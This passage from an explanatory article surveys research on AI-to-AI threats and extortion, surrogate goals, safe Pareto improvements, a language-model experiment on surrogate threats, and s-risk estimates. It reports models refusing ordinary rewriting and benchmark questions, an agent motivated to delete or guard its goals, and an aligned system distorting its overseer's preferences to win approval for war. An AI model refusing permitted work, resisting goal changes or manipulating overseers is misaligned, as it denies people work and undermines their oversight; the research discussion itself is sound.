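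Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that these two requirements conflict. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. If Bob's agent tries to prevent money from being burned only when Alice threatens to burn it, she has little evidence that the agent minds. The agent could spend some of Bob's resources on preventing money from burning at other times, but that would waste them. A system whose goals others could inspect directly would avoid this problem.

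Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several agents share a value. Baumann imagines that a woman and her relatives all want her to stay alive, but each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat against one person's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that person, while a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. Concern about suffering is also shared. If ten powerful agents care about digital minds and each has its own surrogate goal, a threatener may prefer to threaten the minds. The ten would need a common surrogate goal, and Baumann doesn't know how agents that couldn't communicate would settle on one.

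### Where the idea came from

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the term in his 2017 post and credited a conversation with Oesterheld. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar while discussing how to stop an AI system from maximising the opposite of what its designers wanted.

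By Baumann's account, Yudkowsky thought this remedy failed because the agent would not want to keep its new goals. Once it wants to prevent platinum spheres, a threat to make one is a real threat to it. It then has a reason to protect itself with another surrogate goal, or to delete the one it has. Baumann replied that the agent could also come to care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admitted that it wasn't clear how best to arrange this. An updateless agent could keep its original goals and follow a policy of responding to threats to make a sphere as if they were threats against its life.

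Baumann also suggested choosing a surrogate goal whose violation would do good. Bob's agent might mind Alice giving $100 to a hospital, so each executed threat would help patients. Baumann thought this version especially fragile. The agent would have to mind the donation only when Alice made it to carry out a threat, or it would oppose ordinary donations too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked when players can be sure of achieving one even if they can't predict how their game would go. In their example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army to claim the desert, or keep an army at home and let the other have it, and each leaves this decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain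 well. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. By default, neither would go without an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

The countries can instead agree to raise no armies and send only their leaders to claim the desert. They also tell their commissions to treat a clash of leaders as if it were a war. The table gives Aliceland's result first, then Bobbesia's.

| Who claims the desert | Real result with armies | Result without armies, as the commissions count it | Real result without armies |
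|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same numbers in both games, so they should make the same choices. The outcome then changes only if they would have gone to war, in which case the countries get a harmless clash of leaders instead. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country claims the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. Without armies, that average rises to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that they can't end up worse off.

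Call the original game G and the modified game S, and let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach in G. S is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player, where u is the player's real utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds exactly when the outcomes of G can correspond to outcomes of S in a particular way. Whatever the representatives would have done in G, they must reach a corresponding outcome in S, and each corresponding outcome must be at least as good for every player. The players therefore need to know only how play in one game relates to play in the other.

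Establishing that relation requires two assumptions. The first is that the representatives never choose an action if some alternative is better no matter what the others do, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are mild, though the second can fail when the names or context of the options affect what people choose.

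Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise either could cheat by raising an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form an equilibrium if each player does at least as well by default as it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. Promises may be easier to rely on if others can check them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises, such as not to use certain actions, that others can tell have been broken by watching the game.

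Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe one-sided improvements, in which only one player changes its representative's instructions. Surrogate goals are a special case of these. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player may have reason to make such a change instead of committing to whatever suits it best, such as refusing all demands. Other players may resist commitments that plainly hurt them, out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputations, but would have no such reason to resist a change that doesn't hurt them.

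Their approach suits players who can't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends it to players who can assign such probabilities.

### Two models of the threatener's uncertainty

In a 2018 post, Baumann identified private information as another obstacle. Bob may set up his surrogate goal so that burning money looks slightly more attractive to Alice than running advertisements. But only Alice knows what each would cost her, and she may still prefer the advertisements. Bob can reduce this risk by making the surrogate goal easier to threaten, but that weakens his bargaining position.

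*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. If the target gives in, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If it refuses, the threatener may do nothing or carry out the threat. Only the threatener knows its payoff from carrying out the threat, which is θO for a threat against the original goal and θS for one against the surrogate goal. The payoff may be positive, for example because of the effect on the threatener's reputation. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses T if the threat is against the original goal and nothing if it is against the surrogate goal.

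The threatener picks the surrogate goal whenever θS is greater than θO. If p is the probability that it carries out its threat, the target gains

p × T × P(θS > θO).

But a threat that is cheaper to carry out also gives the threatener a stronger position. Using a standard formula for dividing gains, Baumann finds that the target has to concede more on average, by

α × E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, is how credible the threat is. In his example, θO and θS follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of θS is higher by μ. The table applies his formulas with α = 1.

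| μ | Chance that the threat moves | Extra concession | Net gain if p × T = 1 | Net gain if p × T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.33 |

When the threatened harm is small, the target should make its surrogate goal only about as easy to threaten as its original goal, and about half the threats will still target the original goal. When the harm is large, it is worth conceding much more to shift nearly all threats to the surrogate goal. A threat against 10^16 minds would be an extreme case of large harm. But the number of threats is fixed in the model, and a target that was easier to extort would probably attract more.

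Baumann's other 2019 model concerns how vulnerable each goal looks to the threatener. He supposes that its estimates follow lognormal distributions, which arise when many independent factors multiply together. Each has two parameters, μ and σ, and a larger σ means more uncertainty. In one of the model's examples, a vulnerability of x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener. It then threatens the surrogate goal only if

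μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2,

where s stands for the surrogate goal and i for the initial one.

Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the initial goal is. If σs is 1, the surrogate goal must look at least 2.7 times as vulnerable on average before the threatener switches to it, and if σs is 2, about 55 times. This is a serious problem, because threateners will usually know far more about an ordinary goal, such as staying alive, than about a new and arbitrary one. Baumann thinks a target could probably influence the average more easily than the uncertainty. The problem disappears if the value to the threatener is proportional to x, because only the averages then matter.

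### Would targets start refusing more often?

These models assume that the target responds to a surrogate threat as it would to a real one. In a 2021 set of objections listed in CLR's history, Vojtech Kovařík questioned whether this would last. In his example, bandits rob a caravan. If the bandits are armed, both sides get 3 when the caravan gives in and −2 when it resists. If they are unarmed, both sides get 4 when the caravan gives in, because less of the cargo is ruined, but when it resists, the caravan gets 9 and the bandits get −1.

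The two sides could agree that the bandits will come unarmed and the caravan will respond as if they were armed. Both sides are then better off, whatever the caravan would have done. But the merchant who sends the caravan can now order it to resist, which brings in 9 instead of 4. Once more than half of all bandits come unarmed, a merchant does better on average by ordering every caravan to resist. Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons.

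Nobody has to plan this change. Merchants might come to prefer tougher guards without thinking about why, or caravans that resist might prosper and become more common. The compassionate system would have the same incentive to resist, since refusing a threat of meaningless calculations would risk no suffering. If it refused more often as a result, the paperclip maximiser would have a reason to threaten digital minds again.

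Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew of this requirement and that it wasn't so unrealistic. An agent that changes its own goals will base all its later decisions on the new ones. Two people could also send lawyers to bargain for them and agree by contract to pay each lawyer according to the modified game. The lawyers would know that some of the losses were imaginary, but because those losses would affect their pay, they would ignore a client who begged them never to give in. He conceded that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer to begin with, and that the paper had discussed the problem only briefly.

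Another researcher proposed that the caravan commit to responding as it would in a world where bandits always came armed. Kovařík agreed that this would meet his objection but had no idea how to make such a commitment, because that world might have developed very differently. He thought the commitment was more realistic for extremely powerful AI systems. He tentatively concluded that safe Pareto improvements would sometimes help but wouldn't solve every problem with threats. He guessed, with about 75 per cent confidence, that they would resemble things people already do, such as fighting to first blood instead of to the death.

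A recent proposal removes the temptation by making the players pay for disasters that don't happen. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies it to a game of Chicken in which a crash leaves each driver 9 worse off and every other outcome is worth a combined 6 to the two drivers. The drivers write down their choices instead of driving. If both write "straight", they take an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing, pay 24 to an outsider, and divide the loss so that each ends up 9 worse off, as in a crash.

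The outsider buys the right to that money in advance. If each driver goes straight with a probability of one in six, they crash on paper one time in 36, so the right is worth about 0.67. The drivers keep this sum whatever happens, and they have as much reason to avoid a crash on paper as a real one because it costs them the same. They must not commit to a choice before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to be reckless. The method also requires players who can pay each other and an outsider, and who can't influence each other's choices through the sale.

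Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on random games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make agreement harder, because each side could use payments to try to claim more of the gain.

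### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In the experiment published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn as much of its own money as spreading them would cost it. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

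The researchers first had to shape the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial because they would have treated all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final instructions therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones.

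They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on example answers, so that it answers a burning threat as it would have answered the matching ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether a message contains a burning threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the matching ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten message in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.
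- **Three steps with fine-tuned translation.** This is the same, except that the researchers train the model to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation guards against a small version of Kovařík's problem, since a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. The researchers used models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

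For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and counted how often the model gave in. They squared the difference between its rate for burning threats under each method and its original rate for ordinary threats, then averaged across scenarios. Chance alone inflates this average. If a model gave in to both kinds of threat half the time, two sets of 20 answers would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the expected effect of chance, so some of their estimates fell below zero. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

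They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. In these scenarios, a model with a well-made surrogate goal should behave as it did before it had that goal.

| Method | Match between burning and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
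| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The ranking for matching threats was the same for every model. However, GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting tasks that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave results for the three-step method. The prompt changed responses to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method left them almost unchanged.

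The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores didn't suffer. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour the three-step method overall, because the model answers the original message as usual unless the method detects a burning threat.

The results show that language models can treat two kinds of threat alike when researchers have written both and matched their costs. They don't show that threateners would switch from one kind to the other, because the experiment had no threatener to choose between running advertisements and burning money, or to decide whether to believe that Bob's agent minded both equally. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat.

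The scenarios were also simple, since the models could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat may also affect a third party that the surrogate threat would not. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might follow a simple prompt better, or might be better at noticing that a threat to burn money is harmless.

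The method that worked best overall may also be hard to make believable. Its surrogate goal comes from a few extra steps around an otherwise unchanged model, and Bob could remove them as soon as Alice had agreed to threaten her own money. She would need assurance that he couldn't, and the experiment didn't test any way to provide that assurance.

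## How much suffering should be expected from executed threats?

The value of a surrogate goal or a refusal policy depends on how much suffering executed threats would cause without it. No one appears to have published a probability for an executed threat on an astronomical scale. The few published comparisons are rough, and most cover all kinds of s-risk, so an estimate for threats alone has to start from guesses about its components.

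### The parts of an estimate

Expected suffering from executed threats is the product of five factors:

- **Capability:** the chance that several agents will be able to make threats on this scale.
- **Threat:** the chance that, if they can, one of them makes a serious threat against altruistic values, such as concern for suffering.
- **Execution:** the chance that the threatener then carries it out.
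- **Scale:** the share of reachable resources, such as stars and their energy, that carrying out the threat uses.
- **Intensity:** how much suffering each unit of those resources causes.

This estimate counts one threat per future. If threats were common, it would also have to be multiplied by their average number per future. The remedies in earlier sections change different factors. A refusal policy lowers the chance of a threat but can raise the chance that a threat is carried out. A surrogate goal leaves both probabilities unchanged and aims to reduce the intensity of the suffering to zero.

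CLR counts only suffering that people can influence. If two alien civilisations far beyond our reach were threatening each other, their victims would not count, however many there were. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests that some futures may contain so much suffering precisely because suffering is hard to prevent in them. A large amount of expected suffering is therefore not enough to make threats a priority.

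### What researchers have published

In a 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. He reasoned that s-risks require only superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer, and that people who worry about extinction already take superintelligent AI seriously. Anyone who fears extinction but not s-risks therefore has to explain why. But sharing a precondition doesn't make two outcomes similarly likely, since an AI system could kill everyone without creating any minds that suffer.

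Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most explicit numbers in a 2017 LessWrong comment on Daniel's talk. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction risks and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together, these guesses imply that s-risks would have to be at least a thousand times worse than extinction to deserve priority. Christiano was answering someone who thought they might be more than a million times worse. He agreed that anyone who believed this should worry mainly about s-risks, but he didn't believe it himself.

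His ratio gives a probability only when multiplied by an estimate of extinction risk, and those estimates also vary widely. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction before 2100. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk this century at about 1 per cent in an interview around 2020. A hundredth of these figures is 0.19 and 0.01 per cent. Another forum writer, who defends work on s-risks, mentions hearing that they are a tenth as likely as extinction, which would make both results ten times higher.

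The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide mentions two general reasons for thinking s-risks very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents will want to use their resources for something other than suffering. The second reason applies less to threats than to malice, because threats use suffering only as leverage.

Only Baumann, in his 2021 paper, assesses the likelihood of threats in particular, and he gives no number. He thinks it "very unlikely" that large-scale threats will materialise, and doubts that they are any more plausible than the stories people can tell about a third world war. In *Research priorities for preventing threats* he calls threats one of the most plausible ways for an s-risk to come about. Both judgements can be true, because even the most likely cause of an s-risk may be very unlikely.

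*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, examines whether groups with different values could trade their way to a very good future, and treats threats as a major obstacle. Its writers warn that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of such a future. This conclusion assumes that executed threats use "a small but meaningful fraction" of future resources, and the writers acknowledge that they haven't looked closely into the subject.

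Little has been published on this, possibly because learning about threats can make them more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to circulate their work. Some may therefore have better estimates than they have published, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones.

### Breakdowns that nobody has supplied

Baumann also asks how much of the expected harm from threats comes from retaliation rather than extortion, how much comes from threats by humans rather than advanced AI systems, and whether the targets are mostly humans or AI systems. He gives no figures, and nobody seems to have supplied any since.

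The answers would change what is worth doing. If most of the harm came from failed retaliatory threats, refusing extortion would leave most of it in place, and keeping conflicts from escalating would matter more. If humans made most of the threats, police and courts might deter them, as they deter kidnappers. If humans were also the main targets, surrogate goals might not help much, because Baumann isn't sure that people can psychologically adopt them. Much of the research assumes that one AI system extorts another, which is only one of the combinations he lists.

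### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that several agents will be able to make threats on this scale, a 0.1 chance that one of them then makes a serious threat against altruistic values, and a 0.1 chance that it carries the threat out. Suppose also that doing so uses 1 per cent of reachable resources, the same share as the ten stars in the thousand-star example. The expected share of resources is

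0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00003.

In a territory of a thousand stars, that is 0.03 of a star on average. At 10^15 minds per star, that makes 3 × 10^13 suffering minds, more than 3,000 for every person now alive.

Incidental suffering needs fewer conditions. Suppose there is an even chance that a civilisation uses 0.01 per cent of its resources in ways that cause suffering nobody intends, such as careless simulations. The expected share is

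0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005.

This is two-thirds more than for threats.

No evidence supports any of the four numbers for threats. The table shows what happens if all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

| | Capability | Threat | Execution | Scale | Expected share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cut to a third | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.33% | 0.00000037 |
| Original numbers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.00003 |
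| Each tripled | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.0024 |

If all four numbers are three times too high, or all three times too low, the result changes 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). With the lowest numbers, threats use about 1/135 as many resources as incidental suffering, and with the highest, about 49 times as many. If each number were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. But tripling any one of the four is enough to make threats use more resources than incidental suffering.

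Critics sometimes compare concern about s-risks to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an infinite sum in return. If any chance that he is honest justifies paying, anyone can extract anything by promising enough. One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk but argues that it is too high to ignore, partly because there are many separate routes to one. Even with the lowest numbers in the table, the chance of an executed threat is about 1 in 9,000, well above one in a million. Someone who thinks executed threats are improbable enough to ignore would have to think at least one of the steps is much less likely than its lowest estimate in the table.

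### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The scale, for example, has to be the average size of executed threats, which may differ from the average size of all threats.

The average executed threat is smaller than the average threat because targets that care about suffering are more likely to yield to larger threats. Suppose half of all serious threats would use 0.1 per cent of resources, and targets refuse 18 per cent of them. The other half would use 1.9 per cent, and targets refuse 2 per cent of them. Suppose also that threateners carry out their threats after every refusal. The average threat would then use 1 per cent of resources, and threateners would carry out one in ten. But nine out of ten executed threats would be small ones, so the average executed threat would use only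 0.28 per cent. Using this figure instead of 1 per cent lowers the expected share of resources used to carry out threats from 0.00003 to 0.0000084.

As in the illustrative model of private information, that reduction disappears if targets refuse for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat. It also shrinks if threateners can easily enlarge their threats, because there would then be few small threats to lower the average.

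Hostile relations between the agents would raise the estimate, because they make both threats and refusals more common. Suppose that relations are hostile in a fifth of the futures with several capable agents, and that in these the chance of a serious threat and the chance that the threatener carries it out are both 42 per cent. In the other four-fifths, both chances are 2 per cent. Each still averages 10 per cent across all these futures, as before. But 84 per cent of serious threats now occur where relations are hostile, so the chance that a threatener carries out its threat is about 36 per cent. Expected resources rise from 0.00003 to about 0.00011.

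These two corrections nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen. Nobody knows which is larger in reality, and someone who guessed each factor separately could miss both corrections.

Incidental suffering and threats are also linked, because concern for digital minds discourages careless mistreatment but attracts threats. In the exchange with Christiano, Dai found it equally plausible that civilisations that hate suffering reduce its total amount or increase it. Christiano argued that almost all s-risks arise because such civilisations exist, though he guessed that mature ones do more good than harm. In the illustration, the two kinds of suffering together use 0.00008 of resources. If giving compassionate agents more power doubled the chance of a threat and halved incidental suffering, the total would be 0.000085.

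### How intensity could reverse the comparison

These figures measure resources, not suffering. An executed threat probably causes more suffering per unit of resources than a careless simulation, since much of the simulation's computation may go to things that feel nothing. Threats become the larger source of suffering if they cause more than 1.67 times as much per unit, and if they cause ten times as much per unit, they cause six times as much in total.

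Christiano thought that even someone who cares only about reducing suffering should focus on "optimized suffering", the deliberate kind that Shah also singled out. Conflict seemed to Christiano the only sensible route to it among the scenarios in Daniel's talk, apart from causes nobody has yet identified. This supports CLR's focus on threats, although in the same comment he gave the lowest published estimate of how likely s-risks are.

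But a threatener that can cause suffering very efficiently may not need 1 per cent of resources. If a tenth as much would put the same pressure on its target, a tenfold increase in intensity would add nothing to the expected suffering. The increase matters only if the threatener uses its efficiency to make a worse threat, which it might do if the target doubted a smaller one.

Averaging over uncertain intensities can also mislead, because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the suffering from a threat is equally likely to be 1 or 100 times as intense as incidental suffering. In units of incidental suffering, it averages 50.5 times as intense, and threats cause about 30 times as much suffering in total. In units of threatened suffering, incidental suffering averages 0.505 times as intense, and threats cause only about 1.2 times as much. The first method suits someone who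 knows how bad careless simulations are but not how bad a threatener could make things. The second suits someone with the opposite uncertainty. Christiano cited an essay by Tomasik on this problem when he rejected the claim that s-risks are a million times worse than extinction.

### Does most suffering come from a few futures?

In the illustration, only 3 futures in 1,000 contain an executed threat, but these threats account for three-eighths of all expected suffering if intensity is equal. Baumann (2021) asks whether expected suffering is concentrated like this in general. If it is, it makes sense to study specific worst cases, such as executed threats, and otherwise people should look for measures that help in many futures.

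Baumann suggests a lognormal distribution, as in his surrogate-goal model, with factors such as how far powerful agents cooperate and what they value. A larger σ means that a few outcomes account for more of the total suffering. He measures this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every outcome contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if one outcome contains nearly all of it. He gives the formula for the coefficient, and the shares in the table follow from the same distribution.

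| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures | Share in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.2 | 0.88 | 45% | 71% |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 88% | 97% |

If four independent factors each typically varied between futures by a factor of three either way, σ would be about 2.2. The worst outcomes would then dominate by one of the tests Baumann suggests, a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75. They would narrowly fail two others, one of which requires the worst 1 per cent to account for more than half of expected suffering, and the other the worst 5 per cent to account for more than 80 per cent.

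Baumann concludes that worst cases deserve a significant fraction of available resources but not all of them. The closest comparisons he finds support this only moderately. Deaths in war are heavily concentrated in the largest wars, but people don't put all their effort into preventing those. Factory farming is often called by far the largest present source of suffering, but he thinks this is unclear once fishing and insect farming are included.

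His own figures could support a stronger focus on the worst futures. He doubts that expected suffering varies between futures by more than a factor of a million. If suffering were lognormally distributed and that range covered the middle 95 per cent of futures, σ would be about 3.5, and the worst 1 per cent would account for 88 per cent of expected suffering. If the range covered all but 3 futures in 1,000, σ would be about 2.3, and the worst 1 per cent would account for about half. His balanced conclusion requires a narrower range or a different distribution.

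Even if a few terrible outcomes account for most expected suffering, that wouldn't show that threats are responsible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out that those outcomes need not share a single main source of suffering. One might contain an executed threat, another a cruel dictator, and a third vast numbers of neglected digital workers.

### How much can anyone change now?

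CLR's restriction to suffering that people can influence could change the comparison as much as any of the other factors. Suppose work done now could prevent 1 per cent of incidental suffering but only 0.1 per cent of the suffering from threats, the same tenfold gap that Christiano guessed between work on extinction and work on s-risks. With the original numbers and equal intensity, work on incidental suffering would then prevent about 17 times as much suffering as work on threats. But work on threats might instead prevent the larger share, since few people work on them and the easiest improvements may still be available.

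In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé raise a more general doubt about such estimates. They argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best, because it is so hard to find probabilities for far-future consequences that aren't arbitrary. Their approach allows imprecise probabilities, which are ranges of values instead of single numbers. In the illustration, the range for threats runs from 0.00000037 to 0.0024, and the figure for incidental suffering is well inside it, so someone who accepted the whole range could not say which source is larger.

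They propose setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They conclude that this favours helping those alive in the near term over trying to improve the far future.

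## Why did these researchers put threats ahead of aligning single systems?

Much of the research on preventing AI catastrophes concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. CLR focused on conflict instead, and when it introduced its agenda in December 2019, it called s-risks from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of all s-risks. It was comparing conflict with malice and accident, not with alignment. To justify putting threats ahead of alignment, CLR also had to show that aligning each system wouldn't prevent the conflicts it feared, or that people could prevent some of them without alignment.

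### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, tractable if extra effort would solve much of it, and neglected if few people work on it. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities.

A very neglected problem can deserve effort even if it is unlikely to arise. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a problem solves the same share of it, and one field spends $2 million a year while another spends $200 million (both figures are invented). An extra $400,000 would then solve about 90 times as large a share of the first field's problem. If that problem were just as bad as the second field's but a hundredth as likely to arise, the money would do almost as much good in the first field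 as in the second.

CLR offered little evidence of the problem's importance beyond its comparison with the Cold War. In their 2022 posts on conflict between AI systems, Clifton and colleagues assume that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about. They add that the case for this work seems stronger for people who prioritize s-risks.

The argument about tractability is more developed. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes alignment in its beginner's guide as a fundamentally hard technical problem. Even if failure isn't likely by default, bringing its probability close to zero may require developers to build AI in a very different way. Preventing s-risks may be easier, since developers who couldn't give a system the right goals might still be able to keep it from becoming spiteful. But the Center adds that these smaller problems deserve priority only if other people wouldn't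 solve them anyway, and people are more likely to solve easier problems.

Gloor described the main difficulty in 2023. Anyone trying to stop a threat from being carried out has to foresee how people will build advanced AI and what the resulting systems will then do to one another. He thought there was very little reason to trust forecasts that detailed. He also warned of bias, because s-risk researchers had started from a class of terrible outcomes and then looked for ways they could happen, which makes it easy to overrate whatever they find.

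He answered that agents are more predictable than events. An agent tends to preserve its goals and pursue them in many different circumstances, so people who shape the first powerful AI systems might influence what happens much later without forecasting it. This is reasonable, but a threat involves two agents. In the thousand-star example, the builders of the compassionate system could shape how it responds to threats, but they might have no influence over the paperclip maximiser.

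The evidence on neglectedness is mostly about the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) itself. According to its *Transparency* page, volunteers did all of CLR's work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. A funding shortfall made its 2023 budget much smaller than the previous year's. In its review of 2025, CLR asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). It planned to hire one to three researchers for experiments, another to work out when intervening would be safe, and a community coordinator.

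CLR's beginner's guide calls conflict between AI systems neglected even compared with alignment, but it gives no figures for either, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. The comparison above would come out very differently if the gap were tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The guide also notes that a problem is less neglected than it looks if people with other motives are already solving it. For example, diplomats who want to prevent wars between states with advanced AI would also make some threats less likely.

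### Why alignment might not be enough

The compassionate system in the thousand-star example was perfectly aligned, since its makers wanted it to minimise suffering and it tried to. The paperclip maximiser threatened that system because of its concern about suffering, so better alignment would have made no difference. Aligning every system would not remove all the threateners either, because an AI system that faithfully served a ruthless government would make whatever threats that government wanted.

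Progress on alignment could even make some s-risks worse. CLR's guide mentions that alignment could help a malevolent person control a powerful system, and that a system with ordinary human values might fill space with living creatures without preventing their suffering.

Another danger is a near miss. Most goals an AI system could have give no weight to suffering, but if developers teach a system to care about suffering and get one detail wrong, it might try to increase suffering instead. OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind when it tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could.

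Gloor concluded that alignment research's overall effect on s-risks is hard to judge. Even if everyone who does it for altruistic reasons stopped, AI companies would still try to align their systems. He expected its effect, whether good or bad, to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks. He therefore favoured combining alignment research with targeted work, so that together they reduced s-risks overall.

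In a fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) gave a less conventional reason for working on cooperation. Under evidential decision theory, an agent that helps others achieve their goals gains evidence that distant agents who reason similarly are helping it. On this view, it makes sense to pursue a compromise among the values of many agents across the universe, so it matters much more that AI systems, even aligned ones, cooperate well with agents that have different values. This argument will persuade only people who accept such evidence as a reason to act.

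### When would an overseer fail to prevent a conflict?

An aligned system would have good reason to consult the people it works for before doing something irreversible, such as starting a war. Clifton and colleagues therefore ask how two aligned systems could still end up in a conflict that none of those people would endorse after careful reflection.

They conclude that conflict would happen only if at least one system was bad at reaching settlements or misunderstood what its overseer wants, and if consulting the overseer also failed to prevent the conflict. The system might misunderstand how bad the overseer thinks a particular conflict would be, or how the overseer would want to approach an unfamiliar bargaining problem, for example whether to commit early or wait to learn more.

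They describe three situations in which this could happen:

- **Early design choices.** Developers may settle on a design that can't prove what it knows or bind itself to an agreement. When a conflict approaches, the overseer may no longer be able to change it.
- **Corrupted judgement.** A system may unintentionally distort its overseer's preferences. It might, for example, describe a rival's offers in a way that makes every compromise look like surrender, and the overseer would then approve a war that they would once have rejected.
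- **Loss of control.** A catastrophe may leave overseers unable to intervene, so that the system acts on its own mistaken idea of what they want.

These cases show that aligned systems could fight even if nobody wanted them to, but not how likely that is. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that most disagreement about the value of this work is probably about such likelihoods. They also allow that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict.

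Clifton and colleagues also consider the objection that the work can wait, since aligned AI assistants, once they exist, could probably do the same research much faster than people can now. They agree that researchers should leave some questions for later. But they want to prepare for decisions that might come too early for such help, for example by writing a manual for overseers on how to train systems that don't make catastrophic commitments. The manual might include instructions to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. Another reason not to wait is that systems might become misaligned beyond repair before they could help with the research.

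### Why alignment might not be necessary

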